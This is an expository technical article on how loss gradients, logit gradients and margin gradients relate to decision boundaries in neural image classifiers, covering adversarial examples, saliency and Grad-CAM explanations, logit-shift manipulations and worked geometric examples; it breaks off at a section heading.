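# Loss gradients and decision boundaries in neural image classifiers

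## What are logits, loss gradients and decision boundaries?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image one label from a fixed list, such as "deer" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose adjustable constants, the weights, are set by training on labelled images. A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions with the same label, and the surfaces where these regions meet are its decision boundaries. A loss gradient is computed for a single image and lists how much the classifier's error on that image would change with a slight change to each pixel. A computer can calculate this gradient almost as fast as it can classify the image, but nobody can write down the full boundary of a large network. Researchers therefore often use the gradient as a substitute for the boundary when they attack classifiers,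 defend them against attack or try to explain their decisions.

### From pixels to a loss

A digital image is a list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) represents each handwritten digit of 16 by 16 pixels as a column of 256 numbers, or a point in a space with 256 dimensions. Colour images need three numbers per pixel, so the 32 by 32 pixel photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection with ten classes, are points in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Experimenters usually scale the pixel values to lie between 0 and 1, which confines the points to a box. Editing an image moves its point within the box, and a slight edit moves it a short distance. Most points in the box correspond to images that look like television static. Many researchers assume that natural images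 lie near a thin, lower-dimensional part of the space called the data manifold.

The network takes the coordinates of an image x and returns one raw score for each class. The score z_k for class k is that class's logit. Logits can be positive or negative and have no fixed scale, and the classifier's label is simply the class with the highest one. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

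p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose an image gets logits of 4 for deer, 3 for horse and 0 for truck. Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change these probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

Training also needs a measure of error. For an image whose correct class is y, the cross-entropy loss is L = −log p_y, where log is the natural logarithm. The loss for the image in the example is 0.33 if it shows a deer and 1.33 if it shows a horse. The loss approaches zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

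### Where two classes tie

The margin function for the correct class y and a rival k is the difference between their logits, F_yk = z_y − z_k. In the example, it is 1 for deer against horse and 4 for deer against truck. It is positive wherever the network scores y above k, and zero wherever the two scores are equal.

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between two classes as the set of images where their margin function is zero. Taken literally, this includes images where a tiny change cannot alter the label. For example, an image with logits of 1 for deer, 1 for horse and 5 for truck is in the set for deer and horse, but it is labelled "truck" and stays so under any tiny change. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (Lei, He and colleagues, 2022) requires the tie to be for the highest output. An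 arbitrarily small step can change the label only at such a tie, so the decision boundary is the set of images where the two highest logits are equal.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Classification regions of deep neural networks* that the boundary has one dimension fewer than the space around it, like a line dividing a page. For CIFAR-10, the boundary has 3,071 dimensions. At any point where the boundary is smooth, the boundary normal is the direction perpendicular to the surface. The normal is the same everywhere on a flat boundary but turns as one moves along a curved one, and boundary curvature measures how fast it turns.

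Boundary distance is the length of the smallest change that takes an image to the decision boundary. To find it, *The Missing Margin* (2023) takes each rival class in turn, searches for the closest image at which that class ties with the predicted class, and keeps the shortest distance found. A ten-class classifier therefore needs nine searches per image. The search accepts a point once the two classes' outputs differ by no more than 0.001. In deep networks, such searches are not guaranteed to find the true minimum, so a measured distance is normally an upper bound, and the boundary may be closer.

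Which change counts as smallest also depends on the norm used to measure its size. The l2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm, also called the max norm, is the largest change to any single pixel value. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, a limit common in robustness experiments, produces a change with an l-infinity size of 0.031 and an l2 size of about 1.74. Changing only one value from 0 to 1 produces a change of size 1 in both norms, which is smaller than the first change in l2 but much larger in l-infinity. The boundary point nearest to an image in one norm may therefore not be the nearest in the other.

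Boundary distance and the margin function are easy to confuse because both are sometimes called "the margin". Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, distinguish the gap between logits, measured at the network's output, from the distance to the boundary, measured in image space. They warn that a larger gap does not necessarily mean a larger distance. For example, doubling every logit of a classifier doubles every margin function but moves no boundary, because the logits still tie at the same points.

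### Gradients with respect to pixels

Take any quantity that depends on the image and comes out as one number, such as the loss. Raise one pixel value very slightly and note how fast the quantity rises or falls. The gradient is the list of these rates, one for each pixel value. It has the same shape as the image, so one can display it as a picture, and one can also read it as a direction in image space. For a small change δ to the image,

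L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x) · δ

where ∇L(x) is the loss gradient at x and the dot multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. Among all small steps of equal l2 length, a step along the gradient makes this sum largest. In that sense the gradient points in the direction of fastest increase.

The best step is different under the max norm, which lets each pixel value change by at most ε. The largest increase then comes from moving every value by the full ε, up where its gradient entry is positive and down where it is negative. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) based an attack on this rule in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With either norm, the approximation is good only close to x, because the gradient is computed at x and the function may curve farther away.

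A classifier has several such gradients at each image. The loss gradient comes from L, the logit gradient of class k from z_k, and the margin gradient from F_yk. The loss gradient is a weighted sum of the logit gradients, but these gradients generally point in different directions. Only the margin gradient is directly related to the boundary's geometry. At a point where y and k tie for the highest logit, it lies along the boundary normal.

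All of these are gradients with respect to the pixels. Training uses the gradient of the same loss with respect to the weights. It holds the images fixed and changes the weights, step by step, in the direction that lowers the loss, which moves the boundaries. Following a pixel gradient changes the image and leaves the weights fixed, so the boundaries stay where they are. Backpropagation computes both kinds of gradient by working backwards through the network from output to input.

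### Early work on explanations and attacks

Researchers took up pixel gradients for two purposes, the older of which was to explain a classifier's decisions. Paiton and colleagues trace this use to a 2001 paper by Polina Golland and to the work of Baehrens and colleagues. Baehrens and colleagues proposed using the gradient of a class probability to explain why a classifier gave a particular input its label. A large entry in the gradient marks a feature that matters to the label, and its sign shows whether increasing that feature raises or lowers the class probability.

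In one experiment, Baehrens and colleagues trained a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, to tell handwritten twos from eights. They fitted a smooth approximation to it, computed the gradient for each digit and then moved the digit in equal steps along that fixed direction towards the other class. For some twos, the gradient picked out just the strokes needed to complete an eight. Other twos did not turn into eights, and some eights never became twos. They thought this was probably because those eights lay deep inside the cloud of eights. They also noted that the method fails at the centre of a class, where the probability peaks, because the gradient there is zero and has no direction. They suggested that future methods might use distances to the class borders instead, but expected these to take a lot of computation.

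In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the idea to large image networks and presented the results as what is now called a saliency map, an image showing how strongly each pixel is said to affect the classifier's output. They computed the gradient of the predicted class's logit and took, for each pixel, the largest absolute value across the colour channels. In related work on synthesising typical images of a class, they preferred logits to probabilities because a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. The maps carried information about where objects were. In a 2013 competition, they used the maps as the starting point for drawing boxes around objects and got an error of 46.4%, with a network trained only on image labels. The winner, which was not restricted to image labels, had an error of 29.9%.

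The other purpose was to attack classifiers with adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly and deliberately so that the classifier mislabels them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest l2 change that would produce a chosen wrong label, in effect the nearest point in another class's region. They could not solve this exactly, so they minimised a combination of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label. They succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied. Their results on handwritten digits showed that the direction of the change mattered far more than its size. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% of them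 correctly labelled.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits Szegedy and colleagues with first observing the effect empirically. Paiton and colleagues, however, list both that work and a 2013 paper by Battista Biggio and others on evading classifiers as starting points of modern work on attacks.

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the slow search used by Szegedy and colleagues with a single step, x + ε sign(∇L(x)), known as the fast gradient sign method. The best-known illustration, which *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces, pairs a photograph of a panda with an almost identical one that the network labels "gibbon". On handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, the method made one type of network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. This is strong evidence that the loss gradient leads out of the correct region, but weaker evidence that it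 leads to the nearest boundary, because a step of fixed size can cross a boundary even when one is much closer in another direction.

Adversarial training defends a network against attacks by training it on images perturbed, within a fixed size limit, to raise the loss. In Lei and colleagues' version, an inner step looks for the change within the limit that raises the loss most, and an outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the resulting image. The inner step usually follows pixel gradients and the outer one follows weight gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on a mixture of clean images and one-step attacks, and the error on such attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. A network that keeps its labels under small perturbations because of such training is called a robust model, and one trained only on unchanged images is called a standard model.

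Some researchers use the loss gradient to draw the decision boundary. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) averages the gradient over ten noisy copies of an image and uses the average as one axis of a flat slice through image space. It then colours the slice by the labels the classifier gives to 1,681 images on a grid. The map correctly shows what the classifier does within the slice, but whether the slice contains the closest part of the boundary depends on the gradient's direction.

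The simplest classifier is a linear model with two classes, which computes w · x + b and assigns the label by its sign. Its boundary is flat, and *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives the l2 distance from x to the boundary as |w · x + b| / ‖w‖, with the shortest step running along the weight vector w. For example, if an image has just two pixels with values 0.8 and 0.9, and w = (3, 4) and b = −2, then the score is 4, the length of w is 5, and the distance is 0.8. The shortest step is (−0.48, −0.64), exactly opposite to w. If the positive class is correct, the loss gradient points the same way as this step, so following it reaches the boundary by the shortest route. In the max norm, the shortest step instead changes both pixels by about −0.57, and the signs of the gradient entries give its direction.

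Deep networks have many classes, and their logits are not linear in the pixels. Even knowing exactly where the decision boundary lies does not tell us how a network responds elsewhere. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) proves, in an idealised setting, that two training objectives can produce the same boundary while one yields a logit most sensitive at the boundary and the other, cross-entropy, yields a logit equally sensitive everywhere. We therefore need a separate argument before inferring the boundary's position from a gradient taken at an image some way from it, or assuming that the loss gradient there points towards the nearest boundary.

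## How is the loss gradient built from the logit gradients?

The cross-entropy loss depends on the image only through the logits, so its gradient is a weighted sum of the logit gradients, with weights set by the softmax. Regrouping the terms turns this sum into a weighted average of margin gradients, which connects the loss gradient to the decision boundary.

### The derivation

Putting the softmax formula into L = −log p_y gives

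L = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

We now differentiate this with respect to one logit, z_k. The second term contributes exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is p_k. The first term contributes −1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise. Raising an incorrect class's logit therefore raises the loss at the rate p_k, and raising the correct class's logit lowers it at the rate 1 − p_y. *A Note on Knowledge Distillation Loss Function for Object Classification* (2021) obtains the same derivatives and uses the fact that they sum to zero over all classes.

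The chain rule multiplies each rate by the gradient of its logit and adds the results:

∇L = Σ_k p_k ∇z_k − ∇z_y

The sum runs over all classes, including y. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, give the loss gradient in this form. Because the probabilities add up to 1, ∇z_y is the same as Σ_k p_k ∇z_y. Substituting this gives

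∇L = Σ_k p_k (∇z_k − ∇z_y) = −Σ_{k≠y} p_k ∇F_yk

The term for k = y is zero and drops out. The remaining probabilities add up to 1 − p_y, so dividing by that total turns them into weights that add up to 1:

∇L = −(1 − p_y) Σ_{k≠y} w_k ∇F_yk, where w_k = p_k / (1 − p_y)

The weighted average sets the direction of the loss gradient. The factor 1 − p_y, the total probability given to wrong labels, affects only the gradient's length. The minus sign means the gradient points towards smaller margins, and so towards ties. The derivation does not depend on the network's architecture, and the result holds at every image where the logits have gradients.

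Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, arrived at the same weights while looking for better explanations. They wanted to explain why a network chose one class over the others, so they took the explanation of that class's logit and subtracted a weighted sum of the explanations for its rivals. They showed that, for gradients, this is equivalent to explaining the softmax probability. The reason is that

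∇p_y = −p_y ∇L

so the gradient of the correct class's probability lies on the same line as the loss gradient and points the opposite way. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, draw the practical consequence. The gradient of that one probability captures a pixel's whole effect on the loss, whereas with logits one would need the gradients for all the classes.

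### One rival or many

A two-class network has only one rival class, whose weight is 1, so ∇L = −(1 − p_y) ∇F_yk. The loss gradient is therefore parallel to the margin gradient at every image, however far it is from the boundary. If the loss gradient does not point toward the nearest point on the boundary, the cause is the margin function, which may curve between the image and the boundary.

With more classes, the average mixes directions towards several boundaries. A network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, averages 999 margin gradients for each image. The logits determine how broad the mixture is, because the ratio of rival j's weight to rival k's is exp(z_j − z_k). A rival whose logit is 1 lower than another's gets 37% of the other's weight, and one whose logit is 5 lower gets 0.7%.

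The weights do not measure distance to the decision boundaries. If the logits are linear in the pixels, the l2 distance to the tie with class k is F_yk / ‖∇F_yk‖, which depends on both the value and the steepness of the margin function F_yk. A class with a low logit can therefore have the nearest boundary and still contribute little to the loss gradient.

### A worked example

For example, a classifier could sort two-pixel images into three classes, with logits that are linear in the pixels and no limits on pixel values. At some image, the logits are 2, 1 and 0, and their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The correct class is class 1. Softmax gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

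The margin gradient is (1, −1) against class 2 and (2, 1) against class 3. Dividing each margin by the length of its gradient gives a distance of 1/√2 = 0.707 to the tie with class 2 and 2/√5 = 0.894 to the tie with class 3. Class 2 is nearer, and the shortest step to its boundary is (−0.5, 0.5). The loss gradient is

∇L = −0.245 × (1, −1) − 0.090 × (2, 1) = (−0.425, 0.155)

The shortest step to the boundary with class 2 changes both pixels equally, but a step along the loss gradient changes the first almost three times as much as the second. The two directions differ by about 25 degrees because 27% of the weight belongs to class 3, whose boundary lies in another direction. A straight line along the loss gradient therefore reaches the boundary with class 2 after a distance of 0.780, which is 10% farther than necessary. The fast gradient sign method still takes the shortest step in the max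 norm, because the signs of the loss gradient's entries match the signs of that step.

Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number leaves every boundary where it was, but it changes the probabilities and the loss gradient:

| Logits multiplied by | Probability of class 1 | Angle between loss gradient and shortest step | Length of loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.506 | 35° | 0.35 |
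| 1 | 0.665 | 25° | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.867 | 11° | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.6° | 0.05 |

The angle shrinks because the gap between the two rivals' logits grows. At a factor of 5, class 3 has less than 1% of the weight, and the loss gradient points almost exactly at the boundary with class 2. The logit gradients become five times as long, which lengthens the loss gradient, but 1 − p_y falls from 0.335 to 0.007, about a fiftieth, which shortens it. The boundary distance is 0.707 in every row, so we cannot infer it from the length of the loss gradient alone.

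Scaling up the logits does not always improve the direction. Suppose the logit gradient of class 3 is (−3, −3) instead, and everything else is as before. The boundary with class 3 is now the nearest, at a distance of 0.4, but the weights are the same because the logits have not changed. The loss gradient is about 34 degrees from the shortest step. Multiplying the logits by 5 increases the angle to about 81 degrees, because almost all the weight goes to class 2. A straight line along the gradient then meets the boundary with class 2 at a distance of 0.71, although the boundary with class 3 is only 0.4 away. Widening the gaps between the rivals' logits aligns the loss gradient with the margin gradient of the highest-scoring rival, which may not be the class with the nearest boundary.

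### Softmax saturation

Softmax saturates when it assigns nearly all the probability to one class. Its outputs then hardly respond to small changes in the logits. If the dominant class is the correct one, the factor 1 − p_y makes the loss gradient very small. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that random variation from training can easily dominate the gradient in this case. A gradient-based attack may also fail on such an image even though the decision boundary is no farther away than before.

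The gradient of the probability contains the factor p_y(1 − p_y), so it shrinks as p_y approaches 0 or 1. When the network is confidently wrong, p_y is close to 0, and the gradient of p_y nearly vanishes while the loss gradient keeps almost its full length. The two gradients lie on the same line, but their lengths can give very different impressions of how sensitive the classifier is.

Saturation can also create a pattern that looks like a property of the boundary. *Dynamics to decision* describes an idealised setting where the cross-entropy logit changes at the same rate α everywhere. The probability p then changes at the rate α p(1 − p), which peaks at α/4 on the boundary, where p is one half. A plot of this rate would show a ridge along the boundary that comes entirely from softmax.

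Lerma and Lucas consider these effects in heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM takes gradients with respect to the activations of a late layer. Each activation corresponds to a patch of the image, so the method produces a coarse map of the regions that matter to a class. The algebra above applies to these gradients too. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer gradients taken after softmax, but accept that Grad-CAM may work better with logits because its post-softmax gradients tend to vanish.

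They also tried the logarithm of the probability, whose gradient is exactly −∇L. With Grad-CAM, the resulting maps were barely distinguishable from those for the plain probability. This is expected, since the two gradients differ only by the factor p_y, and rescaling a map for display removes any constant factor. The choice did affect RSI Grad-CAM, a variant that combines gradients from a series of images leading up to the one being explained. The factor p_y changes along the series, so the two versions weight its images differently.

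### Logit gradients and probability gradients in practice

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated Wang and Wang's experiments with their own code. In one, they took nine pretrained networks and changed ImageNet pictures in small steps, moving each pixel value by at most 0.003 in total. The steps followed the signs of four different gradients:

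- the correct class's logit gradient;
- the same gradient minus an equal-weight average of the rivals' logit gradients, called mean contrast;
- the margin gradient against the highest-scoring rival, called max contrast;
- the weighted contrast, which has the same direction as −∇L.

Following the weighted contrast reverses a gradient-sign attack, making the correct label more secure. The weighted and max contrasts raised the correct class's probability and the networks' accuracy. The plain logit gradient and the mean contrast mainly raised the correct class's logit, which does not make the label more secure if the other classes' logits rise with it. Eriksson and colleagues found the result unsurprising, since a method that follows the gradient of a probability should do well when judged by that probability.

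In a second experiment, Eriksson and colleagues used a network trained to recognise 200 species of birds, and only pictures whose second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. They drew Grad-CAM heatmaps for one of the two most likely species, kept the areas that counted in its favour and blurred the rest. They then measured its probability relative to that of the other species. For the second most likely species, this relative probability averaged 0.288 in the original pictures. It rose to 0.461 with heatmaps based on logits and to 0.759 with heatmaps based on probabilities. The logit heatmaps marked many features that the two birds share.

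The advantage largely disappeared when one species dominated. For pictures whose runner-up had a probability below 0.1, keeping the favourable areas left the top species' probability at 0.981 with logit heatmaps and 0.979 with probability heatmaps. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this happened because the remaining species often had similar, tiny probabilities, so their contributions tended to cancel out, and because the dominant class's logit gradient was around three to four times as large as the others. High confidence in the correct class therefore does not guarantee that a single rival sets the direction of the loss gradient. One did in the worked example, where multiplying the logits also widened the gap between the rivals.

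Wang and Wang complain that researchers often confuse explanations of logits with explanations of probabilities. Software contributes to the confusion because classifiers built in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, usually leave out the final softmax. A tool designed to explain probabilities may then explain logits without its user noticing.

### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret identify a more basic problem with logit gradients, which can change arbitrarily without changing the network's probabilities. Softmax gives the same output when the same amount is added to every logit, a property called shift invariance. Adding any differentiable function g(x) of the image to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities, labels, boundaries, margin gradients and loss gradients the same, but changes each logit gradient by ∇g(x).

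In the worked example, adding a function with gradient (−1, 0) to all three logits changes their gradients to (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (−2, −1). A saliency map drawn from the logit of class 1 would then be blank. Adding a function with gradient (0, 10) to the original logits instead would make the gradient of class 1 (1, 10), and the second pixel would look ten times as important as the first. The loss gradient stays (−0.425, 0.155) in both cases. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own.

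Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated the problem on VGG19, an image network pretrained on ImageNet. They summed the activations across all channels at the top left position of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. The altered network gave exactly the same probabilities as the original, but Grad-CAM heatmaps based on its logits concentrated on the top left corner. In one picture, the heatmaps for both "soccer ball" and "maze" highlighted that corner, although the original heatmaps had highlighted the ball and some lines on the grass. Heatmaps based on probabilities did not change.

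Lerma and Lucas illustrate the effect with only a few pictures, but the algebra shows that the probabilities and post-softmax heatmaps stay the same, so a larger sample isn't needed. The alteration required no training and no change to the pictures. They point out that anyone with access to a repository of models could make it, and that it would be hard to notice because the outputs don't change.

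This manipulation does not affect loss gradients, but others can. Srinivas and Fleuret consider adding a rapid, low-amplitude ripple, ε sin(mx), to the loss. The loss changes by at most ε, but an entry of its gradient can change by as much as mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 1,000, for example, the loss would change by at most 0.001, while each gradient entry could change by up to 1. Unlike a common shift of the logits, the ripple does alter the loss slightly.

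### Does ordinary training produce such shifts?

Lerma and Lucas built their network by hand, and one could object that ordinary training does not produce anything like it. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits give good reason to think so. They are p_k for each rival class and p_y − 1 for the correct class, which add up to zero, so training never pushes all the logits up or down together through the final layer.

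*Neural Mechanics* (2020) shows what this means for the weights that connect each input of the final layer to all the classes: their sum never changes in an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. With weight decay, a common addition to training that steadily shrinks the weights, the sum decays exponentially towards zero. The paper tracks these sums in VGG-16, a close relative of VGG19, during training on a smaller version of ImageNet.

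The sums usually start small as well. If training begins from independent random weights centred on zero, the average of the 1,000 weights from one input is typically about 3% of the size of a single weight. The average logit then varies little from image to image, so a large common function g is unlikely. The argument is weaker for training algorithms such as Adam, which rescale the update to each weight separately and so may not preserve the sum.

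This reply disposes of the worry that logit gradients in ordinary networks are arbitrary. It does not show that they point towards the decision boundary. Suppose that training has removed the common part completely, so that the logit gradients of all C classes add up to zero. Then

∇z_y = (1/C) Σ_{k≠y} ∇F_yk

When the logit gradients add up to zero, each one is still a combination of margin gradients, but every rival counts equally, however implausible it is. The worked example meets this condition with logit gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The reverse of class 1's logit gradient, (1, 0), is 45 degrees from the shortest step to the boundary in every row of the table, even where the loss gradient is almost perfectly aligned with that step. The formula also fits the finding by Eriksson and colleagues that the plain logit gradient and the mean contrast behave alike, because the two are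 exactly parallel under this condition.

The reply also doesn't help someone who downloads a network of unknown origin. Lerma and Lucas show that further training would not repair their altered VGG19, because the loss does not depend on the added quantity and so its gradient with respect to that quantity is zero. A simple remedy is to subtract the average of all the logits from each one before taking gradients. Any function added to every logit is also added to the average, so the subtraction removes it.

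It is still unclear why logit gradients in standard networks often show recognisable structure, since the loss does not directly constrain the part they share. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also act as an implicit model of how the images in each class are distributed, but they do not explain why ordinary training would produce such a model.

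## When is a gradient perpendicular to the decision boundary?

The margin gradient is perpendicular to the decision boundary at every point on the boundary except a few degenerate ones. The proof is short, but it does not apply to images away from the boundary, where people usually compute gradients. The gradient's direction there depends on how the logits vary between the image and the boundary.

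### Two right angles

Take a point z where classes y and k tie for the highest logit. Suppose that no third class ties with them, that F_yk is smooth near z, and that its gradient at z is not zero. The implicit function theorem, a standard result of calculus, then guarantees that the points with F_yk = 0 form a smooth surface around z. Let γ(t) be any path that stays on this surface and passes through z at t = 0. The margin function is zero all along the path, so its rate of change at z is zero too:

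0 = ∇F_yk(z) · γ′(0)

Here γ′(0) is the direction in which the path passes through z. The dot product is zero, so the margin gradient is perpendicular to this direction. Since this holds for every path along the surface through z, the gradient is perpendicular to the surface. It points to the side where the classifier predicts y.

The gradient must not be zero, because a zero gradient has no direction. For example, F = x1³ has a flat boundary at x1 = 0, but its gradient is zero there. A related problem is that the set of ties might not be a surface at all. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) shows that if a two-class network has smooth activation functions (the nonlinear functions that its units apply to their inputs) and is trained by gradient descent from random starting weights, then with probability 1 its boundary is a surface with one dimension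 fewer than the image space.

A second right angle comes from distance. Suppose z is the boundary point nearest to an image x in the l2 norm. Along any path on the boundary through z, the squared distance ‖γ(t) − x‖² is smallest at t = 0, so its rate of change there is zero:

0 = 2(z − x) · γ′(0)

The shortest step, z − x, is therefore perpendicular to the boundary as well. A surface has only one perpendicular line at each smooth point, so the shortest step and the margin gradient at z must be parallel. For a correctly labelled image at distance d from the boundary,

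z − x = −d ∇F_yk(z) / ‖∇F_yk(z)‖

Fawzi and colleagues rely on both facts when they measure boundary curvature at the end of such a step. The second fact, that the shortest step meets the boundary at a right angle, holds in the l2 norm, but it can fail if the nearest point is at a corner of the boundary or at the edge of the box of valid pixel values. A step can also meet the boundary at a right angle without being the shortest. For example, from an off-centre point inside a circle, the line through the centre meets the circle at right angles at both ends, and one of those ends is the farthest point on the circle.

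### The loss gradient at a boundary point

The loss gradient is a weighted sum of margin gradients, so it is perpendicular to the boundary only if one of them dominates. At a tie between the correct class y and a rival k, let q be the total probability of all the other classes. Then y and k each have probability (1 − q)/2, and

∇L(z) = −((1 − q)/2) ∇F_yk(z) − Σ_{j≠y,k} p_j ∇F_yj(z)

The first term lies along the boundary normal, and the second can point in any direction. With two classes, q is zero and the loss gradient is exactly perpendicular to the boundary. With more classes, its direction approaches the normal as q approaches zero. If all the margin gradients have the same length, the sine of the angle between the loss gradient and the normal is at most 2q/(1 − q). The angle is therefore at most about 13 degrees when q is 0.1, and about 1 degree when q is 0.01.

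In the three-class example from the previous section, the shortest step to the boundary with class 2 leads to a point with logits of 1.5, 1.5 and 0, where class 3 still has a probability of 0.10. The loss gradient there is (−0.65, 0.35), 17 degrees from the boundary normal. The angle exceeds 13 degrees because the margin gradient against class 3 is longer than the one against class 2. At a boundary between two wrong classes, making the remaining probabilities negligible does not help, because the loss gradient still depends on the logit gradient of the correct class.

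In a two-class network, the loss gradient is parallel to the margin gradient in theory, but rounding can turn it into zero, which has no direction. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* reports that this often happened far from the boundary after very long training, because the loss gradients there had become so small. Computing the margin gradient directly avoids the problem, since the margin gradient lacks the factor 1 − p_y that makes the loss gradient vanish.

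### Away from the boundary

The margin gradient at an image x is perpendicular to the surface of points that have the same margin as x. The decision boundary is the surface where the margin is zero, and the two surfaces need not be parallel.

To see how much freedom this leaves, multiply every logit by the same positive function s(x), whose value may vary from image to image. The highest logit stays the highest, so every label and every boundary stays the same. The margin function becomes sF, and its gradient is

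∇(sF) = s∇F + F∇s

The second term can change the gradient's direction everywhere except on the boundary, where F is zero and the term disappears.

A varying s can give the margin gradient at a chosen image x any direction. For example, s(u) = exp(a · (u − x)) equals 1 at x and has gradient a there. The new margin gradient at x is ∇F(x) + F(x)a, which equals any chosen vector v when a = (v − ∇F(x))/F(x). The vector v could even point directly away from the nearest boundary. A classifier's labels alone therefore do not determine its gradients, although training does constrain s, because a varying s changes the probabilities and hence the loss.

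A simple case is F = x1 exp(x2). The exponential is always positive, so the boundary is the straight line x1 = 0, with normal (1, 0). The gradient is (exp(x2), x1 exp(x2)), which at the point (1, 0) equals (1, 1), 45 degrees off the normal. A straight line against the gradient reaches the boundary at (0, −1) after a distance of 1.41, although the boundary is only 1 away. Taking tiny steps and recomputing the gradient after each one gives a curved path that meets the boundary at a right angle, but at (0, −0.5), which is 1.12 from the start and so not the nearest point.

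The gradient can also be perpendicular to a curved boundary. Let F(x) = R² − ‖x‖², so that the decision boundary F = 0 is a sphere of radius R. The gradient at x is −2x, which lies along the line through x and the centre, as does the shortest step from x to the sphere. The only exception is the centre itself, where the gradient is zero and all boundary points are equally near. Making R smaller increases the boundary's curvature but does not change the alignment.

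The margin gradient at the nearest boundary point lies along the shortest step from x to the boundary. The angle between that step and the line of the gradient at x is therefore the angle by which the gradient turns between the two points. In the first example, the tangent of this angle equals the distance to the boundary, so the angle is about 6 degrees at a distance of 0.1 and 79 degrees at a distance of 5.

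Boundary curvature and the turning of the gradient depend on different parts of the Hessian H, the table of second derivatives of F. Fawzi and colleagues compute the curvature in a direction v along the boundary as vᵀHv / (‖v‖² ‖∇F‖), which involves only directions along the boundary. How fast the gradient turns as one leaves the boundary at a right angle depends instead on the mixed entries of H, which pair the normal with directions along the boundary. At the origin in the first example, the entry along the boundary is 0 and the mixed entry is 1. For the sphere, the mixed entries are all 0 and the curvature has size 1/R. Evidence that decision boundaries are nearly flat therefore does not show that gradients at natural images point straight at them.

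For any boundary, there is also a signed distance function, whose gradient always gives the right direction. This function, f, equals the distance to the boundary on one side and minus that distance on the other. Its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, and Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, point out that the step −f(x)∇f(x) leads exactly to the nearest boundary point, so an attack can succeed in one step. They trained a network to approximate this function for the very jagged boundary of a Koch snowflake. They note that the signed distance function of the best possible classifier cannot be built explicitly, because nobody knows that classifier's boundary. Cross-entropy training does not require the network to learn such a function.

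### Networks made of flat pieces

Many image classifiers use the ReLU activation function, which returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU unit is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. As long as no unit switches, the network is a linear function of the pixels. An activation region is the set of images that share one pattern of on and off units, and its walls are where some unit switches.

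Inside an activation region, all logit and margin gradients are constant, and the decision boundary between two classes is flat. If the nearest boundary point lies in the same region as the image, the margin gradient against the class on the other side gives the exact direction of the shortest step to the boundary. If the nearest point lies in another region, the gradient may change direction abruptly between the image and that point.

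Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, describe what the gradient then represents. It is perpendicular to the place where the boundary would be if the linear formula from the image's own region held everywhere. This flat surface may never pass through that region, in which case the gradient is normal to the extension of a boundary piece that does not exist. For example, suppose two classes have the margin function

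F = 3 − x2 − 4 ReLU(x1 − 1) + ReLU(x2 − 2)

At the image (0, 0), both units are off, F = 3 − x2, and the gradient is (0, −1). The linear formula predicts a boundary at x2 = 3, but the second unit switches on at x2 = 2, and the margin stays at 1 as x2 rises further. The nearest boundary point is actually at about (1.65, 0.41), beyond the line where the first unit switches on. It is 1.70 from the image, in a direction 76 degrees from the negative gradient. Recomputing the gradient along the way does not help, because it is zero once x2 passes 2.

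Attacks with many gradient steps usually beat the fast gradient sign method, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that such cases are common. The result is good evidence that gradients change on the way to the boundary, but weaker evidence for missing boundary pieces, because recomputing the gradient also helped in the smooth example x1 exp(x2).

ReLU networks also complicate the proofs. Where two flat pieces of the boundary meet in a ridge pointing towards the image, the nearest boundary point can lie on the ridge, which has no single normal. The Hessian is zero inside every activation region, so it doesn't capture the gradient's changes in direction, which all occur at the borders between regions. Paiton and colleagues avoided this problem in their curvature measurements by using ELU units, a smoother alternative to ReLU.

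### A bound on the turning

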